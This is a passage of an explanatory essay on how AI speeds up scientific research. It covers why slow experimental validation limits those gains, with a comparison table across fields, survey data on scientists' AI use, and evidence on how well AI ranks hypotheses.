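| A-Lab | X-ray analysis, then experts | Most of a day | Large, with more furnaces | Recipes, most handling, first analysis | Ten times a person's samples for 17 days, about twice over 18 months |
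| Cell-free protein | Brightness | 20 hours, but weeks between rounds | Large, in plates of small wells | Recipe design and most tests | Cost per gram down 40% |
| Drug development | Clinical trials | About ten years | Limited by patients and money | Parts of target search and compound design | Candidates perhaps two years sooner, no measured fall in total time |
| Chip design | Simulation, then the finished chip | Months in the factory | Large in simulation, small in the factory | Some layout, and whole designs for small processors | Small processor designed in 12 hours, no measured gain for an advanced chip |

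In all of these cases, extra copies or robots helped only as far as there was a way to pick out the good results. A proof checker does this almost perfectly, but the A-Lab made samples faster than its software could reliably identify them.

The slow step differs in nearly every row, and so does the remedy. A rich laboratory can buy more furnaces, better planning could have shortened the gaps between the protein project's rounds, and companies and governments could speed up recruitment and decisions in drug trials. But if patients have to take a drug for 52 weeks, nobody can shorten that wait, or the wait to measure next month's weather. Grouping all these delays as "experiments" would hide how much of the delay people could remove.

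The table probably makes the contrast between fields look sharper than it is. Quick verifiers help AI succeed, but they also let people see the success sooner. If an AI made an excellent choice of drug target this year and the first trial began at once, patients would normally get the drug in about 2037, so the lack of successes in drug development so far is little evidence of the quality of recent choices. The gains are also in different units, and nobody can convert a cheaper gram of protein and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a common scale or put either into Jones's formula.

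### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Google DeepMind calls the pattern in the table the "validation bottleneck". The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a cycle of proposing conjectures and trying to refute them. AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting one in most fields still takes equipment, staff and time. Google DeepMind thinks the gap between proposing and testing is widening in most disciplines.

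Mathematics is the main exception because, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out, mathematicians and some computer scientists can keep the whole cycle inside a computer. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia checks proofs that nobody has translated into a formal language. One part writes a proof, and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. In a February 2026 challenge with ten unpublished research problems, it solved six within a week, more than any other entrant. Thang Luong, who led the work, hopes that methods for checking mathematics will help other fields, but an argument about a cell can be free of logical errors and still be wrong.

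Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, including automated laboratories. It has an interest in this because it develops AI agents for science and is investing in an automated laboratory. It concedes that such laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds AI research systems, told Hall that automation mostly works for some chemistry experiments and gets much harder with animals.

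### What scientists report

Evidence from across the sciences fits this account, though most of it is scientists' impressions. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 637 scientists, in which 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

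With 637 answers, chance could shift the 44% by about four points in either direction. The online panels may also have included too many heavy AI users, which is a bigger problem. Such users are more likely to have a pile of AI-generated ideas, so the true figures for all scientists could well be lower. The survey also covered only the United States and the United Kingdom.

The scientists also reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 1.2 times as much. But AI's answers need checking, which in the laboratory sciences can mean doing the experiment. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checks. If a quarter of the seven hours goes to checking, and the scientists hadn't already allowed for it, the speed-up falls to 1.15 times.

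Jones has since helped apply his approach to real use of AI, as a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses 207,000 research sessions. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that collecting data takes 29% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions, and that scientists hardly used Claude for most physical tasks. It also reports that research output in statistics and computer science could roughly double with current AI, and could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

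These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they come from a company that sells the AI. A language model also sorted the sessions into tasks, and in a test on artificial transcripts it chose the right task only 69% of the time. The doubling assumes that scientists hand over everything AI can already do. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), that would be 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. Seven hours out of 40 is about 18%. The two studies cover different people and fields, but the gap suggests that scientists could get much more from AI without it becoming more intelligent.

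*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery ten years away. Their answers can't show whether AI has sped up discovery so far.

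In May 2025 MIT disowned a study that had seemed to measure a speed-up in a working laboratory, announcing that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student released in late 2024, reported that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials with AI's help. Many people cited it, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind essay, linked to it. Estimates of AI's effect on materials science should exclude the 44% figure, and arguments that relied on it need other support.

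### Choosing from the backlog

A long list of untested hypotheses is valuable only if it contains good ones and somebody can find them. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the scientists surveyed said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. A laboratory could therefore have a growing backlog and still have few ideas that would change its field.

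AI isn't yet good at sorting such a list. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an experiment in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They judged how new, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and whether they would adopt it. AI systems' ratings of the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the best existing systems.

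In the same experiment, models that answer without working through intermediate steps produced a narrow set of similar ideas, so a thousand copies would have added little. Reasoning models explored a wider range. None of the models proposed on its own that an effect might not exist. People did so more freely, which can save a laboratory from spending time on an effect that isn't real.

However, agreement with experts is only a proxy for being right. The scientists in Evans's experiment favoured ideas that resembled their own and preferred likely ideas to new ones. An AI that copied their ratings perfectly would share these preferences, and might have passed over some of the odd projects that Amodei credits with the biggest advances in biology. A better test would be to run a random sample of the proposed experiments, including some that both the scientists and the AI had rejected, and compare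 both sets of ratings with the results.
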